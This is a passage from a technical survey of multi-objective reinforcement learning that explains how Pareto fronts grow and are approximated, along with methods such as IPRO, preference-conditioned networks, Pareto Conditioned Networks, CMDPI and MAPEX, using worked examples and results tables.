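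(1.75, 0), (1.5, 0.25), (1.25, 0.5), (1, 0.75), (0.75, 1), (0.5, 1.25), (0.25, 1.5), (0, 1.75)

They all have the same total, 1.75, so a vector that is better on one objective is worse on the other, and none dominates another. Different sequences always give different vectors, just as different binary strings of the same length give different numbers. The non-dominated operator therefore deletes nothing, and after T choices the set holds 2^T vectors, which is 1,048,576 at T = 20 and about a trillion at T = 40. If the agent never stops, every point on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2) is the value of some policy, so the set is infinite.

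Discounting causes the growth here. Without it, a policy's value depends only on how often the agent picks each action, so the more than one million sequences of 20 choices give only 21 vectors, from (20, 0) to (0, 20). Mandow and colleagues prove that the set stays manageable if episodes have a maximum length, rewards are whole numbers within fixed limits, actions have deterministic outcomes, and there is no discounting. If an episode lasts at most d steps and each reward lies within a range of width R, a problem with q objectives has at most (Rd + 1)^(q−1) undominated vectors at the start. This is because each objective can take at most Rd + 1 different values, and among vectors that match on all objectives but one, only the vector with the highest value on the remaining objective can be undominated.

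If any of the four conditions fails, the number can grow exponentially. Random transitions can have the same effect as discounting. For example, if an episode has an even chance of ending at each step, a reward's expected value halves with each step of delay.

Deep Sea Treasure meets all four conditions without discounting, which helps to explain why algorithms that store sets do well on it. Mandow and colleagues made a random version in which the submarine can move only right or down, and goes the wrong way 20 per cent of the time when both moves are possible. They solved it for the leftmost columns of the grid, adding one column at a time, and counted the undominated vectors at the starting state.

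| Columns | Original problem | Random version, exact | Rounded to 0.02 | Rounded to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 56 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,542 | 107 | 29 |
| 6 | 6 | 34,243 | 143 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 491 | 108 |

With seven columns, the exact computation exceeded its 96-hour limit. The submarine in this version never returns to a square, so loops did not contribute to the long running time.

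### Policies that depend on time

If the agent in the one-state problem also has a third action, with reward (0.4, 0.4), there are three deterministic stationary policies, because each must repeat one action forever. Their value vectors are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.8), and none dominates another. But a non-stationary policy that takes the first action once and the second forever after gets 1 on the first objective and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 on the second. Its value vector, (1, 1), dominates (0.8, 0.8).

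This policy is not stationary, like the alternating policy in the earlier one-state example. White's 1982 paper, *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*, already allowed for such policies. With two objectives, an agent may want to collect some reward for one and then switch to the other.

In its third round, White's recursion deletes the policy of repeating the third action. The policy survives the first two rounds, where it is worth (0.4, 0.4) and then (0.6, 0.6), but in the third it is worth (0.7, 0.7), and (0.75, 1) dominates it. A user who insists on stationary policies therefore can't run the recursion and then cross out the policies that depend on time, because by then the recursion has deleted a stationary policy they might have wanted.

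### Keeping fewer kinds of policy

Wiering and de Jong (2007) therefore designed a separate algorithm for such users, CON-MODP, described in *Computing Optimal Stationary Policies for Multi-objective Markov Decision Processes*. It handles discounted problems without randomness and computes only stationary policies. To guarantee convergence, it must separately evaluate certain inconsistent policies, which take one action now in the state it is updating and a different one on a later visit.

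In the one-state problem, this restriction leaves three vectors instead of infinitely many, but it rules out everything between them. As a result, a user who judges a policy by its worse objective gets 0.8 when 1 was possible. The restriction also doesn't always keep the set small, since 20 states with four actions each still allow about a trillion deterministic stationary policies.

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) takes a middle course by giving the agent a fixed amount of memory. The method replaces each state with several copies, one for each thing the agent might remember, and looks for stationary policies in the enlarged problem. With two memory states and only the first two actions, the one-state problem has five undominated vectors: (2, 0), (4/3, 2/3), (1, 1), (2/3, 4/3) and (0, 2). Alternating between the actions gives (4/3, 2/3) or (2/3, 4/3),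 depending on which comes first. More memory adds points on the line between (2, 0) and (0, 2), but also enlarges the problem.

Another remedy is to keep only a convex coverage set, which here contains just (2, 0) and (0, 2). It serves every weighted sum, and it also saves data. Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020), in *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models*, assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request. They show that the number of samples needed to estimate the best score for every weighting, to within an error ε, grows roughly as

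m S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

for m objectives, S states and A actions. That is about what it would take to learn each objective separately. The formula counts samples, though, and not the memory needed to store an answer for every weighting.

### Rounding

Most of the million vectors at T = 20 are nearly identical. The twentieth choice changes a vector by only about 0.000002, and few users would care about a difference that small. Mandow and colleagues therefore round every vector to a fixed precision in each round of White's recursion, before applying the non-dominated operator. At a precision of 0.02, the one-state problem can have at most 101 vectors, because the first objective lies between 0 and 2 and the operator keeps at most one vector for each rounded value.

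The saving depends on the number of objectives. With q objectives, the set has at most ((Rn + 1)/ε)^(q−1) vectors after n rounds at precision ε, where (Rn + 1)/ε is rounded up before it is raised to the power. With R = 1, n = 20 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 1,050 vectors for two objectives but about 1.1 million for three.

Rounding errors also accumulate. Each round adds an error of up to ε/2 and passes on the previous error multiplied by γ, so the total can reach

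ε / (2(1 − γ))

Rounding to a precision of 0.02 can cause a total error of up to 0.02 with a discount factor of 0.5, and up to 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Without discounting, the error can grow by up to 0.01 per round. Mandow and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the sets but check the sets' accuracy by experiment. In the six-column problem, rounding to 0.02 cut the set from 34,243 vectors to 143 and left the hypervolume at 252.6.

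At a precision of 0.1, the hypervolume rose to 253.0, slightly above that of the exact front. At least one vector on the rounded list was therefore slightly better than any deterministic policy could achieve.

Their other test, a version of the Pyramid in which the agent can return to squares it has already visited, was much harder. Within a 12-hour limit, they could solve a 3 × 3 grid at a precision of 0.005, but a 5 × 5 grid only at a precision of 1.

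### What a tolerance costs the user

Say that a set is within t of the front if, for every vector v on the front, it contains a vector v′ that falls short of v by at most t on any objective. For a user with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which are nonnegative and sum to one, this gives

w · v′ ≥ w · v − t (w₁ + w₂ + …) = w · v − t

The smaller set contains a vector that scores at most t below the user's best vector on the full front. The same limit holds for a user who judges a policy by its worst objective, since lowering every objective by at most t lowers the smallest value by at most t.

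For example, the three policies II, TI and TT are within 0.05 of the full front in Space Traders. TI is faster than DI and its chance of success is only 0.05 lower, while TT is faster than DT and its chance is 0.0425 lower. A user with a weighted sum therefore loses at most 0.05. (In fact they lose nothing, because these three policies are a convex coverage set.)

The units matter when reading such a limit. If a success is worth 100 units of time, a shortfall of 0.05 in the chance of success is equivalent to 5 units of time. Setting a separate tolerance for each objective would often make more sense, and the possible loss would then be the weighted sum of the tolerances.

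A hard threshold removes the protection. Suppose the trader's client requires a success chance above 0.88 and a mean time of at most 16 units. DI meets both conditions, with a success chance of 0.9 and a mean time of 14.5, but it was not stored. Of the three stored policies, TI and TT are too risky and II is too slow, so the client has no acceptable policy. A client with only the first condition would have to take II, which is 7.5 units slower than DI.

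A smaller tolerance makes this less likely, but no tolerance above zero rules it out. In the one-state problem, a user who needs at least 1 on both objectives can accept only (1, 1). A set that contains (0.99, 1.01) and (1.01, 0.99) and continues at the same spacing along the whole line is within 0.01 of the front, but none of its vectors meets this user's requirement.

### Walking along the front

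Two recent papers avoid passing sets backward, for users who accept randomised policies. The achievable value vectors then form a polytope whose corners belong to deterministic stationary policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* proves that two corners joined by an edge belong to policies that differ in only one state, except in cases that would have probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities were drawn at random.

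An algorithm can therefore find the front by moving from each corner to its neighbours:

1. Choose any weighting with all weights positive and solve the resulting single-reward problem, to get one policy on the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state, and discard the dominated ones.
3. Work out which edges and faces join the current policy to those that remain.
4. Keep each edge or face that is best under some weighting with all weights positive, and add its corners to a queue.
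5. Take the next policy from the queue and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

In Space Traders, we can start from TT. Changing one leg gives IT, DT, TD and TI. Of these, TI takes the least extra time per unit of success gained, about 66.7, so the edge from TT to TI is on the front. From TI, the safer policy with the lowest rate is II, at 90, compared with 120 for DI. No policy is safer than II, so the walk ends there. The two rates, 66.7 and 90, are the switching points for weighted sums, and the algorithm found them without trying any weightings after the first.

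With 20 states and four actions, each policy has only 60 neighbours out of about a trillion policies. The algorithm visits each corner on the front once, but the front may have a great many corners. It also requires the transition probabilities. The proof assumes discounting and a positive chance of starting in every state.

With three or more objectives, the corners alone don't determine the front, because an edge can lie on the front even when none of the faces that meet there do. The algorithm therefore has to test edges and faces separately. In tests with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions, it recovered every face of the true front. The running time of the comparison method, which started from all undominated deterministic policies, grew exponentially with the number of actions.

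*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves similar results for systems that run indefinitely and are judged by their average cost per step. It assumes that every stationary policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. The policies at neighbouring corners again differ in one state, so an agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone.

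Luo and Pappas also give a formula for the probabilities. Suppose a user wants the midpoint between two policies, and the state where they differ takes up 20 per cent of the time under the first and 40 per cent under the second. The agent should then follow the first policy in that state with probability

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1/3

The first policy needs a probability below one half because the agent takes twice as long to return to the state after following it. One application is a sensor that has to save energy by choosing when to transmit. A simple threshold rule achieves each corner of the front, so the whole front can be computed without solving a decision problem.

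The edges help users whose thresholds apply to averages. A trader who needs a success chance of 0.88 can take the indirect route out of A with probability 0.2, teleport otherwise, and always return by the indirect route. The mean time is 8.5 + 0.2 × 13.5 = 11.2 units, compared with 14.5 for DI. For a user who insists on deterministic policies, the exact front found this way still lacks DI and DT.

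### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) designed Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which can find policies like DI and DT one at a time. IPRO searches the space of value vectors by repeatedly using an ordinary single-objective learner, which they call a Pareto oracle, to look for a policy whose value vector lies in a particular region.

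IPRO starts by finding the best and worst values of each objective separately, which gives a box that must contain the front. For Space Traders, the box runs from (0.7225, −22) to (1, 0), and the search for the best values has already found II and TT. IPRO then queries the oracle for an undominated policy that beats the box's lower corner on both objectives.

Suppose the oracle returns TI, whose value is (0.85, −8.5). IPRO then rules out every vector that TI dominates, because no user would want it. It also rules out every vector better than TI on both objectives, because TI is undominated and so no policy can achieve such a vector. Two rectangles remain, one for safer but slower policies and the other for faster but riskier ones. IPRO queries the lower corner of each. The query at (0.85, −22) returns DI, and the query at (0.7225, −8.5) returns DT.

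Four smaller rectangles remain. IPRO queries the oracle once in each, and closes all four because the oracle finds no policy in them. IPRO has found the whole front in seven queries, four of which only confirmed that nothing was missing.

A user can reduce the number of queries by setting a tolerance t, so that the oracle searches only for policies that beat the corner by at least t on every objective. With t = 0.1 and TI again as the first answer, the next two queries fail because DI improves on its corner's success chance by only 0.05 and DT by only 0.0425. IPRO stops with II, TI and TT, the same set that contained no suitable policy for the client with two conditions.

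Röpke and colleagues prove that, with a positive tolerance and an oracle that always answers correctly, IPRO finishes after a limited number of queries. If the range of each objective divides into k steps of size t, the maximum for d objectives is

k^d − (k − 1)^d

With ten steps, that is 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. The count grows exponentially with the number of objectives, as it does for rounded sets.

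At every stage, IPRO also calculates a limit on how much it could still be missing. Röpke and colleagues state this limit as a distance between vectors, but Space Traders shows that it holds only for shortfalls, the amounts by which a found policy is worse than a missing one. After the first query, the limit is 0.15. The missing policy DI differs from TI, the nearest policy found, by 6 units of time, which exceeds the limit. But DI is slower than TI, and its only advantage is 0.05 in the chance of success, which is within the limit. For a user whose preferences are a weighted sum, only the shortfall matters, so the earlier argument about tolerances still applies.

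With no tolerance, IPRO approaches the exact front only in the limit. In a later and fuller proof, Röpke also has to assume that IPRO eventually returns to every region that still matters, and that each query there has some chance of making real progress. Otherwise, IPRO could keep making ever smaller improvements in one region and never find a policy in another.

IPRO leaves much of the difficulty to the oracle. Finding a deterministic policy with memory that beats a given corner is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Röpke and colleagues instead use neural networks, which receive the reward collected so far as memory. These networks can miss a policy that exists. If a later answer contradicts an earlier failure, IPRO uses its record of queries to correct the boundaries, but it doesn't correct errors that no later answer contradicts.

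IPRO was tested with three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) and compared with three existing network methods. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) are meant for problems without randomness, while GPI-LS and Envelope learn policies for weighted sums. The table shows the largest distance from any policy on the reference front to the nearest one the method found, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

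| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

Each of the older methods did badly on at least one problem, whereas IPRO with A2C was close to the best on all three. On Minecart, where an agent collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel, IPRO with PPO or A2C also had the smallest worst-case loss over a sample of increasing utility functions that were not weighted sums. IPRO generally needed more training steps than the other methods because it learns one policy per query. The step counts exclude a pre-training phase, and Röpke and colleagues supplied the corners of the box in advance.

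The reference front was the combined output of all the methods, so a policy that every method missed would not lower any method's score. A more serious limitation is that none of the three test problems combines random transitions with a front that weighted sums cannot fully reach, as even Space Traders does. IPRO's main attraction is that it can handle this combination. Deep Sea Treasure has a front that weighted sums cannot fully reach, but no randomness. Minecart is random, but its designers gave it a convex front, and MO-Reacher has no randomness and a mostly convex front.

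## Neural networks that take the weighting as an input

A table with one set of vectors per state works for two planets or a grid of 60 squares. It fails for an agent that sees camera images or the joint angles of a robot, because it may never encounter exactly the same state twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually solves this with a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes a description of the state and outputs one Q-value for each action. Similar states get similar outputs, so experience in one state improves the estimates for others.

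### Why sets do not fit

A network has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of undominated vectors varies between states. In Space Traders, there are three at planet B and five at planet A. The vectors also have no natural order, so a training rule would have to specify which output to compare with which vector. Van Moffaert and Nowé faced the same matching problem when they considered labels. A network's estimates are also never exact, so small errors keep moving vectors into and out of the set.

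Van Moffaert and Nowé had suggested learning the shape of each front instead of a list of points. Reymond and Nowé followed this idea in *Pareto-DQN* (2019). One network predicts the immediate reward of each action. A second network takes the state and values for all but one of the objectives, and outputs the best value of the remaining objective for each action. The algorithm recovers a set by feeding in a range of values and deleting the dominated results. The number of outputs does not depend on how many vectors the front contains.

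At planet A, the second network would receive a mean time and output a chance of success. The correct answers are 1 at −22, 0.9 at −14.5, 0.85 at −8.5 and so on, but the network also outputs something for the times in between, where no deterministic policy exists. In Deep Sea Treasure, the last two treasures are worth 74 after 17 steps and 124 after 19. A straight line between them gives 99 after 18 steps, where there is no treasure. This false vector is undominated, so the updates pass it back to earlier states as if it were real. The number of inputs to try also grows quickly. With 50 values per objective, there are 50 inputs for two objectives, 2,500 for three and 125,000 for four.

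### One vector per action

The more common approach does without sets. A preference-conditioned network receives the state and the weighting w, and outputs a single value vector Q(s, a, w) for each action. The agent takes the action whose vector has the highest weighted sum, and the user changes its behaviour by changing the input. A perfect network for Space Traders would give these outputs at planet A, where k is again the number of time units that one success is worth:

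| k | Indirect | Direct | Teleport | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (0.85, −12) | (0.765, −5.5) | (0.7225, 0) | Teleport |
| 80 | (1, −22) | (0.9, −14.5) | (0.85, −8.5) | Teleport |
| 100 | (1, −22) | (0.9, −14.5) | (0.85, −8.5) | Indirect |

The vectors change between the first two rows because the best route home changes at k = 66.7.

Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli used the weights as an input in 2012, and Abels and colleagues applied the idea to deep Q-networks in 2019. Training typically draws a new weighting for each episode. The environment returns the whole reward vector regardless of the weighting, so the agent can store each step in a replay buffer and later use it to train the network for any other weighting.

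The simplest update resembles Q-learning. For a given w, it finds the action in the next state that scores best under w and moves the network's output toward

r + γ Q(s′, a*, w), where a* maximises w · Q(s′, a′, w) over a′

Runzhe Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, search over other weightings as well:

r + γ Q(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over a′ and w′

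The algorithm still scores outputs with the user's weighting w, and uses the other weighting w′ only to select which of the network's outputs to score. It considers outputs for other weightings because a policy learned for one user may be better for another than anything the network has learned for that user directly.

Suppose the network has trained little at k = 80. At planet B, it has the correct vector for the teleporter, (0.85, 0), but its estimate for the indirect route, (0.8, −10), is too low. These vectors score 68 and 54, so the simple update passes the teleporter's vector back to A. The network has trained more at k = 100, where it has learned the correct vector for the indirect route, (1, −10). This vector scores 70 at k = 80, so the envelope update passes it back instead, and the agent finds TI before its estimate at k = 80 improves.

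The word "envelope" refers to the upper boundary that the network's outputs trace as the weighting varies. The method is close to Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration, except that the network generates the vectors on the hull when the algorithm needs them, and in practice the algorithm searches only a sample of weightings. Searching more weightings also raises the risk of error. If the network overestimates a vector for any weighting in the sample, the algorithm is likely to select that vector when it takes the maximum, which spreads the error to other weightings.

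Training uses two measures of error, one comparing whole vectors and the other comparing only their weighted sums. The first gives more information about the correct answer but is hard to minimise, because the best vector changes abruptly when a new weighting makes a different policy best. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan therefore start with the first measure and gradually shift to the second.

The update maximises a weighted sum, so it can never select DI or DT. This is consistent with the envelope method's large error on Deep Sea Treasure in the comparison with IPRO.

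### Asking for a return

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) replaces the weighting with a desired return vector and a desired number of remaining steps. The network receives these along with the state and outputs a confidence score for each action. A user who wants the treasure worth 74 can ask for (−17, 74) in 17 steps, even though no weighted sum favours that treasure.

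The network learns by imitating the agent's own past actions. Suppose the agent took action a in state s and collected a return R over the next h steps. Whether or not R is a good return, a is a correct example of how to get R from s in h steps. The algorithm therefore turns each step of each episode into a labelled example, with (s, h, R) as the input and a as the label, and trains the network as a classifier. This avoids a source of instability in Q-learning, which moves its estimates toward targets that change during training.

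The agent acts randomly in the first episodes. After that, it picks an undominated return from its records, raises one objective by a random amount, and gives the result to the network as the desired return. The increase is at most one standard deviation of that objective among the undominated returns, which keeps the desired return close to those in the network's training data. After every step, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the desired return, much as Van Moffaert and Nowé's agent tracks its target. To keep the records varied, the algorithm gives priority to episodes whose returns are close to the undominated ones but not crowded together.

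Reymond and colleagues compared the conditioned network with an evolutionary method and with the Radial Algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each direction in objective space. On Deep Sea Treasure, only the network found all ten policies. The Radial Algorithm found only the two at the ends of the front, but its hypervolume was 98 per cent as large as the network's. The two differed more on a measure of the largest shortfall from the true front, where the network scored 0.04 and the Radial Algorithm 0.67. The network also had the best scores on Minecart and on a simulated crossroads, where it controlled the traffic lights from images. In grid worlds with two to nine objectives, the evolutionary method matched or beat the network on the shortfall measure with up to four objectives, but did worse with more. The Radial Algorithm needed too much computation beyond five objectives.

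The method suits only problems without much randomness, because a return from one episode includes that episode's luck, whereas the value vectors in the earlier sections are averages. In Space Traders, if the trader teleports twice and both attempts succeed, the episode's return is (1, 0). That is better than every other possible return, so it will eventually be the only undominated one on record. The user then sees a single option, which appears to guarantee success in zero time. An agent given this return as its target will teleport twice and fail in more than a quarter of its missions.

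### A utility with one answer per weighting

Later work mostly kept the weighting as an input and changed the training or the utility function. One reason to change the utility function is the jump that Yang, Sun and Narasimhan had to work around. In Space Traders, one such jump comes at k = 90, where the best policy switches from TI to II. An ordinary network's outputs vary continuously with its inputs, so it can only approximate this jump, and near k = 90 it may output a blend of the two policies' values.

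Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smooth version of the Tchebycheff method instead. Its utility function is

u(v, w) = −τ log Σ exp( wᵢ (Iᵢ − vᵢ) / τ )

Here v is a policy's value vector, and I is a point at least as good as any achievable vector on every objective. τ sets the amount of smoothing, and as τ approaches zero, the utility approaches minus the largest weighted shortfall, as in the original method.

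In Space Traders, let I be (1, 0), let a unit of success count for 150 units of time, and set the smoothing to one unit of time. The best policy is then a mixture that follows II with probability 0.403 and TI otherwise, and its value is about (0.91, −13.9). The probability of following II rises to 0.406 if a unit of success counts for 151 units of time, and falls to 0.232 if it counts for 100. By changing this weighting, the user can reach points between TI and II that a weighted sum cannot single out.

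Each weighting has only one best return vector. Maximising u means minimising the sum of exponentials inside the logarithm. This sum is strictly convex when all the weights are positive, so its value at the midpoint between two different vectors is lower than the average of its values at those vectors. If two return vectors tied for best, their midpoint would therefore be better than both. Randomised policies can achieve this midpoint because their value vectors fill a polytope, so no such tie can exist. A weighted sum gives the midpoint of two tied vectors the same score as the vectors themselves, so ties along a flat side of the polytope are possible.

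Kubo and colleagues also prove that every point on the front is best for some weighting, and that the best vector moves by at most a constant times the change in the weighting, as long as no weight falls below some fixed positive minimum. The minimum is necessary because the curve flattens along an objective as its weight approaches zero. If two objectives have shortfalls between 0.1 and 1, and both τ and the minimum weight are 0.1, their formula gives a constant of about 2.2 million. So the theorem rules out jumps but still allows the best vector to change very quickly with the weighting, although it changes gradually in the Space Traders example.

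Their algorithm, CMDPI, finds the best policy for a weighting in rounds. Each round computes the return vector of the current policy and uses the slope of the utility at that point as a temporary weighting. It then improves the policy for that weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. At the best mixture in the Space Traders example, the temporary weighting is exactly k = 90, where TI and II tie, and the penalty keeps the policy from jumping to one of them. After n rounds, the utility falls short of the best possible by at most a constant divided by n.

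These results hold for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the algorithm can compute every quantity exactly and each state has a positive chance of being the starting state. They also assume that the user accepts randomised policies, so a solution such as a 40 per cent chance of II doesn't help someone who insists on a deterministic policy.

Nothing comparable has been proved for neural networks, and the deep version departs from the theory in at least one important way. In the exact algorithm, the temporary weighting comes from the return at the start and is the same in every state. In the deep algorithm that Kubo and colleagues set out in full, it comes from the network's estimate of future returns in the current state. If success again counts for 150 units, this rule takes the indirect route at planet B with a probability of about 0.72, while the best complete policy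 always takes it. The trader who applied a safety threshold separately at each planet made the same kind of mistake.

Kubo and colleagues tested the deep version of CMDPI on eight tasks with discrete actions, training each method eight times for two million steps. The table gives each method's average rank among the six methods, where 1 would mean first on every task. Expected utility is the best score that any vector in the method's set achieves for a given weighting, averaged over many weightings.

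| Method | Rank by hypervolume | Rank by expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC, a simpler version with the same utility | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo, another conditioned policy | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL, Lu and colleagues' method with an entropy bonus | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL, a set of separate policies | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI's lead in hypervolume is clear, though it came first on only three of the eight tasks. Its lead in expected utility is smaller than the uncertainty in the ranks. On the FishWood task, it had the highest hypervolume but the second-lowest expected utility. On Deep Sea Treasure, which a small table can solve completely, its hypervolume was about half that of C-MORL. The continuity theorem may be useful for designing networks, but these results do not show that CMDPI would serve a user better.

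### Conflicting objectives and collapsed policies

A single network can also learn one safe average behaviour and ignore the weighting. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures partly to conflicts between objectives. Many algorithms learn from an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. If an action has an advantage of +4 for speed and −4 for energy, the two sum to zero under equal weights, and the agent learns nothing from the action. In tests on simulated robots, the objectives pulled the network's parameters in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. Adding up the advantages early removed 60 to 65 per cent of their total size.

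Their method, D³PO, applies the weights later. It builds on PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly and limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. D³PO applies this limit to each objective separately, then combines the results using the weights. The order affects the update only because of this limit and because D³PO rescales each objective's advantages.

A second addition discourages the network from ignoring its input. It compares the policy's behaviour under two nearby weightings and penalises any departure from

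difference in behaviour = α × difference in weighting

where α is a constant. This makes behaviour vary with the weighting, but it does not specify the direction. It can also penalise correct behaviour, since in Space Traders TT is the best policy for every weight on success from 0 to about 0.985. Ambadkar and colleagues report higher hypervolume and expected utility than earlier methods on problems with up to nine objectives, with up to 99 per cent fewer parameters than collections of separate policies.

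### Starting from trained specialists

All these methods need every reward signal from the start of training. But a team may train a robot to run fast and only later decide that it should also save energy. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) start with one trained policy per objective, called a specialist. They also use each specialist's replay buffer and its critics, the networks that estimate future returns. If a specialist has a critic for only one objective, they train critics for the others on data from its replay buffer.

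Their method, MAPEX, fills in the front one policy at a time:

1. Measure the returns of the existing policies and choose a gap between two neighbours on the front, favouring wide gaps.
2. Take the midpoint of the gap and turn its direction from the origin into a set of target weights.
3. Draw stored steps from the specialists' buffers in proportion to these weights.
4. Score each stored action by the weighted sum of its advantages, as estimated by the critics.
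5. Train a new policy to imitate the stored actions, giving more influence to those with higher scores.

On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX needed about 100 steps of further experience to match a front that MOPDERL, an evolutionary method starting from the same specialists, took about 100,000 steps to reach. That is 0.1 per cent as many steps, not the 0.001 per cent stated in the abstract. The training count excludes the test episodes in which MAPEX runs its new policies to find gaps in the front, and the two to four million steps per task used to train the specialists.

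With equal total budgets, MAPEX reached only 47 to 84 per cent of the hypervolume of MORL/D, a method that trains for many weightings from the start, on four of five robot tasks. On the fifth, a swimming robot, its hypervolume was almost twice that of MORL/D. Thakar and colleagues tested only problems with two objectives. They note that the method cannot discover skills missing from the specialists' data, and that a compromise may perform badly if the specialists behave very differently, for example if one walks and the other crawls. A team with existing specialists could therefore use MAPEX to get a first view of the trade-offs with little computation before deciding whether to run full training.

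Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the envelope update, also train a network on stored data in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The network, FP2, receives both a weighting and a desired return. It trains first on a large collection of recorded robot episodes, then on the best of them. To test it on unfamiliar weightings, they left out 30 per cent of the data. FP2 improved hypervolume over the best earlier method by a median of 0.98 per cent across 36 comparisons.

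Yang and colleagues also measured how well the returns matched the requested weightings, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test with the hopping robot, the second stage of training improved the front, raising hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08 (in units of ten million), but the agent became worse at reaching the requested point on it, and this alignment score fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

### Whether the agent follows the weighting

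Hypervolume and expected utility cannot detect this kind of failure, because they are calculated from the set of returns, regardless of which weighting produced each one. For example, a faulty Space Traders agent might follow II when k is below 66.7, TI when it is between 66.7 and 90, and TT when it is above 90. Its three policies form a convex coverage set, so its expected utility is perfect, but it gives the slowest policy to users who want speed and the riskiest to users who want safety.

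Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, add that an agent can score well on hypervolume even if it finds good solutions only some of the time. They propose two more measures for their benchmark, a set of simulated city-planning problems. One is the share of the agent's solutions that none of its other solutions dominates. The other, the ordering score, measures whether returns rise and fall with the weights. A network designed for graphs greatly increased hypervolume on their larger problems, but they found a trade-off between this wider coverage and how well the agent followed the weights.

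The most direct test so far is *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026), which compared a version of PPO that receives the weighting with two agents that cannot respond to it. One was ordinary PPO, trained on a single reward. The other trained on randomly drawn weightings but never received them as an input. The researchers used three games with three objectives each: Tetris, a version of Snake with many snakes, and a battle game (MOBA) between two teams of five. They trained every agent with 30 random seeds, selected the best runs, and tested those with 30 evenly spaced weightings.

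| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Ordinary PPO | 1.330 | 2.31 |
| MOBA | Weighting hidden | 0.345 | 1.65 |
| MOBA | Weighting as input | 0.365 | 1.69 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.168 | 1.99 |
| Snake | Weighting hidden | 0.310 | 1.76 |
| Snake | Weighting as input | 1.021 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.127 | 5.68 |
| Tetris | Weighting hidden | 0.118 | 5.71 |
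| Tetris | Weighting as input | 0.428 | 5.82 |

In MOBA and Snake, ordinary PPO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility because it played better, even though it does not receive the weighting. The agent that receives the weighting scored higher on both measures only in Tetris, where the difference in expected utility was small.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues measure how returns respond to the weights using Spearman's rank correlation. For each objective, they rank the 30 tests by the weight on that objective and again by the return, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, 0 means no consistent relation, and −1 means the return always falls.

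In Tetris, the correlations were 0.87 for clearing several lines at once, 0.73 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.70 for rotating them. In MOBA, they were 0.74 for gaining experience and 0.52 for staying alive, but only 0.06 for destroying towers. In Snake, they were 0.96 for avoiding death, −0.16 for eating food (not statistically significant) and −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes, so more weight on eating remains tended to produce less of it.

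The researchers suspect that the design of the rewards caused the result in that last case. The snake receives 0.01 for eating remains, 0.1 for eating food and −1 for dying. Even with a weight of 0.9 on remains and 0.05 on each of the others, the penalty for one death is larger than the reward for five pieces of remains. This explains why the weight might have little effect, but not why the effect runs in the wrong direction. A higher weight on remains may leave too little weight on avoiding death, so that the snake dies early and eats less of everything.

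However, a low correlation does not prove that an agent is ignoring the weighting. A perfect Space Traders agent, tested at 30 evenly spaced weights on success from 0 to 1, would follow TT 29 times and II once, because the range of weights that favours TI falls between two tests. Its rank correlation for success would be only about 0.31. An agent could also score 1 with a change no user would notice, such as a success rate that rose steadily from 0.850 to 0.851 across the whole range. Rank correlation is therefore most useful alongside the size of the change and the best return available for each weighting.

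The published correlations describe selected runs, not an average over all 30 seeds, so they cannot be used to estimate how often training produces a responsive agent. The study also covers only one algorithm that receives the weighting, and others might do better or worse. It does establish that the usual scores can rank an unresponsive agent above a responsive one.

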